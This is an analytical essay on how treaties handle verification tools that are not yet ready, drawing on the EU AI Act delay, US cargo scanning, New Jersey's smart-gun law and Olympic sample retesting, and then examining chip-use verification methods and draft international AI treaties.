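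The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the trigger and kept the two final deadlines as fixed dates, mainly for predictability. Under the Commission's version, a company might have had only six months' notice of when its duties began. It would also have had to guess when the Commission would consider the support adequate, because the proposal had no precise test for that. With fixed dates, companies can plan their work and governments can prepare their regulators without waiting for the Commission to act.

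A fixed date also removes a possible reason to write standards slowly. Industry experts do much of the work on European standards, and under the Commission's proposal slow progress could have postponed their employers' duties, at least until the final deadline. But the duties now can't begin early even if the standards are ready, so the EU has in effect given every company the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

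The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the first set of duties would have applied. Supporters of delay needed a new law because, without agreement, the original date would have stood. This put pressure to finish on them, and also on anyone who thought the original date unworkable.

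The change also shows how much the firmness of a date depends on the procedure for changing it. The EU postponed these duties in about eight months, and it could do so again if the standards are still missing in 2027. Dates in an arms control treaty would be much harder to move if amendments needed every party's consent.

### When the date comes before the tool

The main objection to a dated start is that a legal deadline cannot make a tool work. If the date arrives before the tool is ready, the parties may damage the treaty by ignoring the obligation, meeting it only on paper, or repeatedly granting exemptions, as the United States has done with its deadline for scanning incoming sea cargo. In arms control, installing a poor monitor could be worse than having none, because it could miss a violation while reassuring everyone, or reveal secrets that the host had a right to protect.

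A review before the date answers part of this objection if it comes early enough for industry to respond to the result and addresses a question that evidence can settle. The sulphur review met both requirements. The Tier III review was early enough, but its scope left out the conditions in which ships would use the equipment. Reviewers of a verification tool should test it under normal working conditions and also have someone try to defeat it.

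A treaty can allow a single extension of fixed length for tools that are nearly ready. This gives cautious states some protection without letting them postpone the obligation year after year. The treaty can also make the extension hard to obtain. In the treaty on stored warheads, for example, the parties might have to install container monitors from 1 January 2032. The Technical Commission would publish its test results by the start of 2030, and if no monitor had passed, two-thirds of the parties could postpone the date once, to 1 January 2035.

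If no monitor works in 2035 either, a final deadline for installing one would force the parties to amend the treaty or break it. The drafters can avoid this by making the final obligation something the parties already know how to do, like the extra inspections in the strong warhead clause. The deadline then remains enforceable even if engineers fail to build a working monitor, and a state that dislikes inspections has a reason to help them succeed.

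## The rules that apply while no tool has been approved

In the strong warhead clause, each party admits four inspections a year at every site until the Technical Commission approves a monitor. Those inspections are the clause's interim rule, the rule that applies until a named body approves a better verification tool. Many treaties have no interim rule for the tools they mention, so their existing requirements continue. For example, a state that disliked wide-area sampling faced no extra requirements while the IAEA's Board had not approved the method.

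### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new monitor would place a burden of 4 a year on a party, counting money, disruption and any risk to its secrets. The burden would be 10 with on-site inspectors and 0 with no monitoring. Whether the party gains by approving the monitor depends on the interim rule.

| Interim rule | Yearly cost before approval | Yearly cost after approval | Effect of a ten-year delay |
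|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 4 | Saves the party 40 |
| Inspectors on site | 10 | 4 | Costs the party 60 |

Under the second rule, the party even has a reason to pay for trials. If trials would bring approval five years sooner, the party could spend up to 30 on them and still gain.

Only costs that the party bears have this effect. If the treaty's organisation pays the inspectors and their visits are brief, inspections might cost the host 3 a year. This is less than the monitor's 4, so the host would again gain by delaying.

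The figures don't include what a party gains from having the other parties monitored. A party that values monitors in its rivals' facilities at more than 4 a year would approve them even if nobody is monitoring anything yet. The interim rule matters most for parties that care little about monitoring their rivals.

### A party that wants to cheat

A party that plans to break the treaty also cares how likely each method is to catch it. Suppose it gains 30 from a year of undetected cheating and loses 30 if it is caught. Inspectors have a one-in-five chance of catching the party in a given year, and the monitor has a nine-in-ten chance.

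- With no monitoring, cheating brings in 30.
- With inspectors, it brings in 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 − 10 = 8 on average.
- With the monitor, it would bring in 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 30 − 4 = −28, so the party would do better to comply and pay 4.

This party is 12 a year better off with the inspectors, although they cost it more than twice as much as the monitor, so it will oppose approval of the monitor. Drafters could change its mind by raising the cost of inspections from 10 to more than 22 a year, but honest parties would have to pay that too. Making inspections more effective would be better. If inspectors had more than a two-in-five chance of catching the party, it would prefer the monitor even if inspections still cost 10.

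If approval requires consensus, the cheat can block the monitor on its own. In a treaty with 60 parties, each of the other 59 would then keep paying 6 a year more than necessary. If two-thirds of the parties can approve the monitor, the cheat needs 20 others to vote with it against approval. Honest parties have no reason to do so while inspections cost them more than the monitor would, but they might well do so if the interim rule were no monitoring. An expensive interim rule therefore works best with a majority vote.

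Requiring consensus to approve the monitor has another disadvantage when the interim rule is expensive. A party with no sites pays nothing for inspections. It could therefore block the monitor to keep a rival subject to inspections, or demand a concession in exchange for its vote.

A party may have an honest reason to keep choosing inspectors over a cheaper monitor, though other parties will be suspicious. If it thinks the monitor would expose a weapon design, the monitor's total burden on it, including that risk, could be 12 rather than 4. Independent tests of what the monitor records would help the other parties judge that objection.

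### When the interim rule is too harsh

States can also refuse to join if they expect approval of the monitor to take too long. Suppose a government looks 20 years ahead. It would gain a net 4 units a year once the monitor is in use, but lose a net 2 units a year under inspections until then. If it expects approval after five years, it expects a total gain of 50 units and joins. If it expects approval after 15 years, it expects a total loss of 10 units and stays out.

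If the interim rule is to close the site, at a cost of 30 a year, the government would lose 50 overall even if it expected approval after five years. Some AI treaty drafts contain a rule of this kind, requiring parties to switch off chips that nobody can verify. Such a rule creates a very strong incentive to develop verification tools, but only for states that have joined the treaty.

Drafters can make the choice less stark by making the interim rule slightly more burdensome than the tool is expected to be, then increasing that burden on set dates. The strong warhead clause does something similar by adding inspections from 2033.

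### New Jersey waits for a smart gun

Two American laws show how such incentives work in practice. Both created obligations that depended on immature technology. Unlike a treaty, each law bound people who could not decline to join, and the legislature that passed it could rewrite it by an ordinary vote.

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law to promote "personalized" handguns, usually called smart guns, which fire only for an authorised user. The state had already put $1 million into research. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, once one production model had been delivered to a dealer in any US state, New Jersey's Attorney General would report the delivery and officials would then draw up a list of approved smart guns. Within about three years of the report, New Jersey dealers could sell no other new handguns, with exceptions such as police weapons and antiques.

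The law set a reasonable test of quality by requiring a smart gun to be as reliable as ordinary handguns. But it changed nothing in the interim, so makers, dealers and buyers who disliked the ban could avoid it indefinitely, as long as nobody in the country sold a smart gun.

In 2014, shops in California and Maryland announced that they would sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fires only near a special watch. Angry calls and messages followed, and the Maryland shop's co-owner said he had received several death threats. Both shops dropped their plans, according to MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014). Loretta Weinberg, the state senator who had sponsored the New Jersey law, admitted that it was holding back the technology it was meant to promote. She offered to repeal the mandate if the National Rifle Association promised not to stand in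 the way of smart guns, but got no reply.

The law also required the Attorney General to report every six months on whether a smart gun was available. A local chapter of the Brady Center, a gun control group, had to sue in May 2014 to get a report, according to Courthouse News. That November, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office published its *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2014), which found that no qualifying gun was available, so the ban did not begin.

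New Jersey rewrote the law in 2019. FOX 29's *Murphy signs bill aimed at making smart guns available* reported that dealers would only have to offer a smart gun and could keep selling other handguns. A state commission now decides which smart guns qualify, and dealers have to offer one only after the commission has approved one.

This made the obligation much lighter, but delay still carried no penalty. In 2023 the head of Biofire, a smart-gun company, said he would not submit its pistol to New Jersey because approval would trigger the law, according to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*. His company opposes all smart-gun mandates, including ones that would increase its own sales.

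Three smart guns were on sale in the United States by June 2026, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026). The board, which decides which handguns dealers may sell in Maryland, takes the timing as evidence that New Jersey's original mandate held the technology back. That is plausible, but the mandate was probably not the only obstacle. The guns reached the market about five years after New Jersey repealed it, and the board still does not consider any of them broadly reliable. Large manufacturers have still not entered the market.

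The choice of trigger made the incentive worse. One shop could have brought the ban into force across a whole state, so opponents knew whom to pressure. A treaty would have a similar weakness if an obligation began when any company started selling a working monitor, because companies that expected to be monitored could discourage their suppliers from making one. Drafters can reduce this risk by having a technical body commission and test the monitor.

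### The cargo deadline that kept moving

In 2006 Congress passed a law that would require sea cargo to be scanned only once the Secretary of Homeland Security found a suitable system. A year later Congress replaced that condition with a fixed start date. Under the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, a container loaded on a ship abroad on or after 1 July 2012 may enter the United States only if it was first scanned at a foreign port with both imaging equipment and radiation detectors.

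The Secretary may postpone the date by two years at a time, any number of times. Each time, the Secretary must certify that at least two of six problems exist. The six problems include systems that are not available to buy, too many false alarms, ports with no suitable space, and serious disruption to trade.

According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, 611 ports shipped 9.8 million containers to the United States in the 2008 fiscal year. That is almost 27,000 a day. If scanners raised false alarms on 1 per cent of them, staff would have to examine about 270 harmless containers every day.

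US customs officials tried full scanning at six foreign ports but later cut the trial to one. In October 2009 GAO recommended that they assess whether full scanning was feasible and suggest alternatives if it was not. GAO told Congress in 2012 that they had done neither.

Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, postponed the date in May 2012, citing the effect on trade and the lack of space at foreign ports (FreightWaves, *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*). Her successor, Jeh Johnson, postponed it again in 2014 and called full compliance "highly improbable" (SecurityInfoWatch, *Maritime cargo scanning mandate extended*). A third extension moved the date to July 2018, and in 2016 GAO reported that the department still had no workable way to comply.

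While the Secretary kept postponing the deadline, officials had to screen every container for signs of risk and scan or search any they considered high-risk before it left an American port. This was a real check, but it cost shippers and foreign ports much less than scanning everything. If the Secretary had let the deadline take effect, the law would have kept out nearly all sea cargo. No Secretary was likely to do that, so the ban put little pressure on ports to buy scanners.

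The extensions may have been good policy, since nobody had shown that full scanning was practical or worth its cost. But officials could delay further with only a certification and a report to Congress. Congress could instead have required them to scan a larger share of containers at American ports with each extension. The department would then have had a stronger reason to find a workable system, or to prove to Congress that none existed.

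### Keeping evidence until a test exists

An interim rule can also require parties to preserve evidence so that others can test it later. Olympic officials have done this with athletes' urine and blood since the 2004 Games in Athens, according to the International Olympic Committee's *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. After laboratories test the samples during the Games, officials store them, and they now have ten years to retest a sample, up from eight originally.

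The retests can sometimes find a banned drug that a laboratory missed years earlier. Many athletes who took anabolic steroids in 2012 passed their tests because the drugs had almost left their bodies. A newer method detects metabolites, the substances the body turns a drug into, for much longer. This method found most of the violations in the London 2012 retests, according to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The agency has run the retesting programme since 2018.

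| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games period | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found | 65 | 73 |
| Violations per 100 retests | 6.2 | 2.7 |

The IOC withdrew 31 medals from the London Games, eight of them gold. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of the 73 violations.

Officials chose which samples to retest based on risk, so these rates do not measure how common doping was. For London, they gave early priority to the samples most likely to reveal doping. By November 2017, 584 retests had led to 44 cases, according to IOC (2017). More than 2,000 further retests added only 29 cases, some of which came from a separate investigation of Russian athletes. A treaty body with a limited budget could similarly store a lot of evidence and test the most suspicious part.

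Officials also have to decide when to retest. Each sample contains little urine, so an early retest may use up material that a better method could have examined later. But if they wait, a cheat can keep competing. Before the 2016 Games in Rio, retests of the Beijing and London samples led to the suspension of 41 athletes who could otherwise have taken part (IOC). The International Testing Agency (2023) planned to retest the Rio samples in two stages, with those from athletes who were still competing retested before the 2024 Games and the others in 2025.

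Arms control inspectors could store swipe cloths, air filters or sensor recordings for later analysis. Analysts at the test-ban treaty's data centre, for example, could run newer software on old seismic recordings. A host may worry that future methods will reveal secrets as well as violations. Joint custody, like that of the INF Treaty's neutron detectors, would help address this worry and make it harder for a suspected state to replace or destroy the evidence.

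### Deterrence and its limits

Storing evidence can deter cheating even if no good test exists yet, but the penalty has to be large. The party in the earlier example gains 30 from a year of unmonitored cheating and keeps that gain until a later test exposes it. If the penalty for exposure is 30 and the eventual test catches nine in ten cheats, the average penalty is at most 27, so cheating is still worthwhile. If the penalty is 60, cheating stops being worthwhile once the party believes the test has more than about a 56 per cent chance of arriving before the evidence expires.

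The Olympic figures are better evidence that keeping samples exposes violations than that it deters them. Athletes in Beijing and London could have known that officials would keep their samples, yet at least 138 violations took place. Nobody knows how many other athletes the practice deterred.

Storing evidence gives a guilty party another reason to block a new test, because approval would expose its past violations as well as future ones. Treaty parties, unlike athletes, might have a vote on which methods laboratories use, and under a consensus rule a violator could block approval until the time limit for using the evidence had passed. Drafters could let a technical body use any validated method on stored evidence without a new vote, or pause the time limit while a proposed method awaits approval.

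Retesting can be slow even when it works. Officials took a sample from the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov on 12 August 2016, and a sports court disqualified his fifteenth-place Rio result on 18 September 2026, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*.

When a stored doping sample later tests positive, sports officials can give the medal to someone else. If a stored swipe sample proved in 2036 that a state had secretly separated plutonium in 2026, the other parties could impose sanctions and demand inspections, but the state might have had a bomb for most of that decade. Storing samples cannot stop a violation that is under way, so a treaty on weapons that could do serious harm before anyone tests the evidence also needs inspectors or some other check that works now.

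## What AI treaty drafts say about future verification tools

A company can train a powerful AI model within months and then copy it quickly. A treaty limiting AI would therefore also need checks that work while a violation is under way. No such treaty exists, but researchers have written several drafts, which have to provide for verification tools that engineers have not finished.

### What inspectors would need to find out

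Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. The chips are expensive, only a few factories can make them, and they use a lot of electricity. Data and software are much easier to hide, so most proposals concentrate on the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into four parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

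- the declared models and their outputs came from the declared data and code
- those models meet the agreement's rules, such as passing a safety test
- the declared work accounts for everything the known data centres did
- nobody has a hidden data centre.

Much of the research concerns chip-use verification, or ways to learn what kind of work AI chips are doing. This verification matters most under an agreement that bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models, because the same chips can do both.

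### Tools that inspectors could use now

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this could begin immediately if governments allowed access, but that most other methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which need no new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

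Counting chips only works at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden sites was their weakest part. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard for comparison), but may miss smaller ones.

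Public records help but leave large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending the chip a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this among the methods possible with existing technology, although export officials do not yet use it. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone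 who extracted the key could fake the location.

### Tools in trial or on paper

A data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how heavily its chips are being used, but not what they are computing. Software that combines power, network and chip-activity readings can identify the type of work more reliably. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that such software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. However, the operators were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as other work, such as a climate simulation.

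Inspectors could also make training impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. For example, if inspectors put slow connections between groups of 128 chips, each group could still run a model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together. Scher and Thiergart thought this would need only minor changes to existing equipment. The method would become less reliable if engineers found ways to train with less communication.

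Another method is to rerun some of the work that an operator has declared.

1. The operator records each job and gives the verifier a hash of the record. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, so if the operator later alters the record, the hash no longer matches.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching records to a data centre that both sides trust.
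4. That data centre reruns the jobs and tells the verifier only whether the results match and the work was allowed.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsified one record in a thousand. The same formula gives the chance that random air samples hit a krypton plume. The number of checks needed does not rise with the total number of records, so the method could work at very large sites. But rival states would first have to build a data centre that they both trust. Chips also do not always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a job, which could help an operator hide some false records.

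Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to make it harder for an operator to leave a job out of its records. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. It would also rewrite parts of each message and even out the timing, because an operator could hide a signal in either. An optical splitter would let the operator see what goes to the verifier and confirm that it contains only hashes.

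The device is still a design. Its inventors expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device could make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the data centre, but it could not stop the run itself.

Finally, chips could report their own activity. Leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can show that a chip ran a particular program without revealing the data. Some also count their own operations, but manufacturers added these counters to find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through its built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread enough. A project that started in January 2027 would reach that point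 between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

| Tool | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Usable now | Cover only known sites |
| Satellite searches | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts | May miss smaller sites |
| Power and network readings | Work with cooperative operators | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Rerunning declared work | Designed | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
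| Hashing data at the edge of a site | Designed; a demonstration could take months | Does not show work inside the site |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | Years of development and replacement | Rivals cannot easily inspect the chip |

### Where the estimates differ

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Devices placed beside the chips might take only months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years. States would also struggle to prove that these features had no hidden purpose, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

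Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices placed next to the chips. They think a determined state could probably get around both these devices and features inside the chips until research has advanced substantially, and they don't estimate when that will be. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods using published research and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature.

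The two views are partly about different achievements, building a device in a few months and validating it. Showing that the device works against a rival intelligence agency with access to the building would be much harder than demonstrating it in a laboratory.

States could compensate for imperfect tools by combining them. Harack and colleagues calculate that a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of beating one tool and a 5 per cent chance of beating another has a 1 per cent chance of beating both. This holds only if the tools fail independently, and a state that secretly brought in extra cables might defeat two at once.

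Koopmanschap and Barten are most confident about known sites. They consider the proposed checks there technically sufficient already, because inspectors can shut down any data centre they cannot verify. Verification looks much more feasible if the parties accept such shutdowns, and the best-known AI treaty draft depends on them.

### A duty to accept methods chosen later

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks.

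The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that many. Runs above 10²² calculations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each party must move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site.

The draft uses the number 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. But a cluster of that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find. Scher and colleagues expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to track down. To find the smallest groups, governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work.

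An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it from day to day. Under Article VII(1), parties "accept continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared sites, using methods that the technical body will determine and update. The article lists inspectors, cameras, power and network readings, reruns of declared work, and features inside chips, but does not limit the body to these.

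The draft's commitment is much stronger than the test-ban treaty's duty to examine satellite monitoring. If a state ratified the draft in 2028 and the technical body chose a device for hashing network traffic in 2030, the state would have to let inspectors install it without an amendment or new ratification. This obligation would apply even if nobody had built the device when the state joined.

Article VII(5) relaxes this for military and intelligence sites, where the technical body can use more automated methods and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some parties may think this unfair. The provision also means the most sensitive sites would rely most on automated tools, which are the least developed.

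### Chips that nobody can verify

Article VII(3), the draft's interim rule, applies when the technical body finds that current methods cannot provide "sufficient assurance" about some chips. Their owner must then switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. At 2025 prices, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would have more than $300 million worth of chips idle. Like the rule that closes an unverifiable site, this gives owners a strong reason to want better tools but could deter states from joining.

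The rule is weaker for the United States and China, the two most important parties, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If the body found that it could not verify a Chinese data centre, China could apparently veto the finding and keep the chips running. The United States could do the same for its own data centres, but a country such as Brazil or India would first have to join the Council.

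"Sufficient assurance" is also undefined. The technical body could demand near certainty from one country and much less from another, and the draft includes no published test that either country could use to challenge the result.

Article VI applies a similar rule to chip factories. Where monitoring is not feasible or not in place, they must stop making AI chips until the technical body declares that acceptable measures exist. This reverses the approval trigger, because approval restores a permission instead of starting a duty. A factory owner therefore loses money until the tool is approved.

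Here, the United States could veto a declaration that would let a Chinese factory restart, even if the monitoring worked well, and China could do the same to an American factory. Either could do so to weaken a competitor or to win a concession on something else.

Under Article VII(6) of the draft, the technical body also "will lead research and engineering" on better tools, and the parties will support this work. This is an obligation of conduct, and the details would go in an annex that nobody has written. The Council members would fund the body, but they must agree on the size of its budget, so one reluctant government could leave the research underfunded.

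Article VIII protects existing verification tools by restricting research that would undermine them. One example is research on training a model across many small, scattered sites, which would make chip counts and site inspections less useful. The restriction would be hard to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do some of the research. Cold War monitoring treaties did not try to stop scientists from making the treaties' monitoring instruments obsolete.

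### "Proposes" or "may change"

Article VII refers to Article III for the procedure for updating methods, but the draft is unclear about whether the technical body can make changes itself or only propose them. Under Article III(4)(d), the body "proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguard protocols", but under Article XIV(1), it "may change specific definitions and implementation methods", subject to a veto by the Executive Council.

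Suppose the body circulates a new method, the United States approves it, and China does not reply. If the body can only propose changes, the Council, which decides by consensus, presumably has to adopt them, so the old method would stay in place. If the body can make changes itself, the new method applies because nobody vetoed it.

The commentary supports the second reading, because it describes a technical body that can decide quickly, subject to a veto. The difference matters only when a government is slow or prefers not to object in public, because an open Chinese objection would block the method under either reading. Neither article sets a time limit for a veto, so the parties could not be sure when a new method was final.

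In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip groups that parties must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. These changes last 30 days. This emergency power does not cover verification methods, so if someone found a way to defeat a monitoring device, the head could not use the power to order a replacement, though the rule on switching off chips might apply.

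Changes to the treaty's articles take effect when all the Council members agree, and no other party has to ratify them. A legislature outside the United States and China that approved the treaty would therefore be accepting future changes to its articles as well as new verification methods. If it disliked one of these, its government could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to give up its larger groups of AI chips or have them permanently disabled.

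The Council must also call a review conference every three years. The clause doesn't mention new technology, and it lets the other parties take part but not make decisions. Scher and colleagues suggest that three years may be too long. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If the draft's research restrictions had no effect, the computation needed would fall to 1/27 of its original level by the first review.

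However, Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models without waiting for a conference, to see whether the treaty's limits need changing. The reviews would mostly give other countries a chance to comment.

### A related draft with different votes

The website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a related draft with a similar structure. But the draft's revision article gives individual Council members less power and the other parties more.

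| | MIRI draft | Related draft |
|---|---|---|
| New verification method | The technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member | The secretariat, with a majority vote of the Council |
| Change to the articles | Consensus of the Council | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days if the Council recommends it |
| Can a party outside the Council block a change to the articles? | No | Yes |
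| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |

Majority approval makes little difference in a Council of two, because a majority means both members. In a Council of 15, eight members could approve a new sensor against the wishes of the United States and China. That would stop either country from blocking better tools, but it would also make both less likely to join. Scher and colleagues gave the two countries vetoes because they think no AI agreement would work without both countries.

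The 90-day rule is a silence procedure like the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention's annexes, but it has no second stage in which a conference can outvote an objector, so one objection appears to be enough to defeat an amendment. If the Convention's annexes had worked the same way, Russia's objection would have defeated the Novichok proposal in April 2019.

The procedure would still help with amendments that nobody strongly opposes, by avoiding the delays that caused the early shipping amendments to fail. It could also bind a country to a new article that its parliament never discussed. At least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment before the procedure applies.

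### Proposals that start with less intrusive checks

Both drafts would impose demanding checks soon after entry into force. Other proposals would introduce verification gradually, so states can gain confidence in the tools before relying on them.

Harack and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first, cryptographic escrow, uses the same kind of fingerprint as the reruns. A state commits to a list of its data centres without showing it to anyone, then reveals entries later or when another party challenges it. The delay can shrink over time, for example from a year to a month.

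Escrow is useful only if somebody opens part of the list. Suppose a state lists 40 sites and describes four of them falsely. If inspectors opened five entries at random, they would have about a 43 per cent chance of opening at least one false one. If nobody opened any, the state could lie safely for as long as the delay lasted. Harack and colleagues recognise this as the main danger.

A state could also start with a fixed number of exemptions for particular sites or jobs, and the agreement could reduce that number over time. The exemptions would still reveal some information, for example roughly what share of a country's chips is used for military work. Alternatively, a neutral organisation could carry out the early inspections and hand over to the parties' own inspectors later.

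Harack and colleagues propose these techniques but do not draft treaty text. They do not specify when a delay should shrink or who decides. Unless the treaty sets a date or provides for a vote, the lenient first phase could become permanent, because a state that likes its exemptions has no reason to give them up.

Scher and colleagues also describe a four-stage route to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with declarations and early research on verification, then exchange confidential information about data centres and work on prototypes. In the third stage, they would test chip-use verification together while negotiating limits on training. The full treaty would apply only in the fourth stage, so the trials would come before the obligations, as with the seismic network for the test-ban treaty. The stages have no dates, and Scher and colleagues call them a hypothetical scenario,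 not a recommendation.

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the same problem, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They suggest turning broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They conclude that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

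A state may refuse a good verification device because its rival designed it, and better engineering alone cannot solve that problem. Joint research could help. If engineers from both countries build the device and try to defeat it together, each government has its own evidence about what the device does. Soviet officials did something similar when they took apart some of the neutron detectors used under the INF Treaty.

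Writers in China and the United States see promise in cryptographic proof. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on a website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, that cryptography can show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model or its data. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes a similar argument about a US-Chinese treaty. But Ansari places cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model among the least mature verification methods.

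### What existing agreements require

No AI agreement in force appears to oblige states to develop or accept new verification tools. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. It requires parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

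Each party to the convention must have its own national oversight bodies and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations, consider amendments and help the parties exchange information about technological developments. The last task loosely resembles a technology-review clause, but it doesn't mention verification methods. The convention has no international inspectors and does not cover national defence.

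National rules also rely mainly on what companies report. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States or Britain had an independent technical way to check the reported figures. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' reports do not remove the need for outside verification.

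### The July letter and the talks between Washington and Beijing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. IFP, a think tank in Washington, says more than 1,300 people signed the letter.

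The letter is a request for research and international effort, not a treaty proposal. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that both countries need verification technologies to slow down without simply trusting each other. The signatories' support also matters because their companies operate the data centres and could host trials, though a company can hardly oblige a foreign government to accept the resulting device.

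Neither China nor the United States appears to have announced a commitment to develop or accept verification tools, though the two governments have started to talk. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After the presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details.

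IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and shared guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build technical capacity for verification. Countries could act on both recommendations without a treaty.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through chip export controls.

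Export controls could lead to better verification tools. Officials need to know whether exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* presents this as a chance to test methods for later international agreements. The tests would show whether the methods work against smugglers, but they might do little to persuade China to trust them, because China would have good reason to suspect a tracking device that the United States developed to enforce restrictions against it.

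## Which devices could be used in an AI treaty

Older treaties dealt with distrust of a rival's monitoring equipment in several ways, and some of those ways would work for AI.

Finding AI chips proves little by itself, though, unlike finding missiles or nerve agents. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Sarin, by contrast, has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

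AI technology also changes much faster. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, but the same researchers estimate that AI abilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Ansari notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, which soon makes a fixed limit obsolete. Data centres replace their chips every few years, and a monitor built for one generation may not work on the next.

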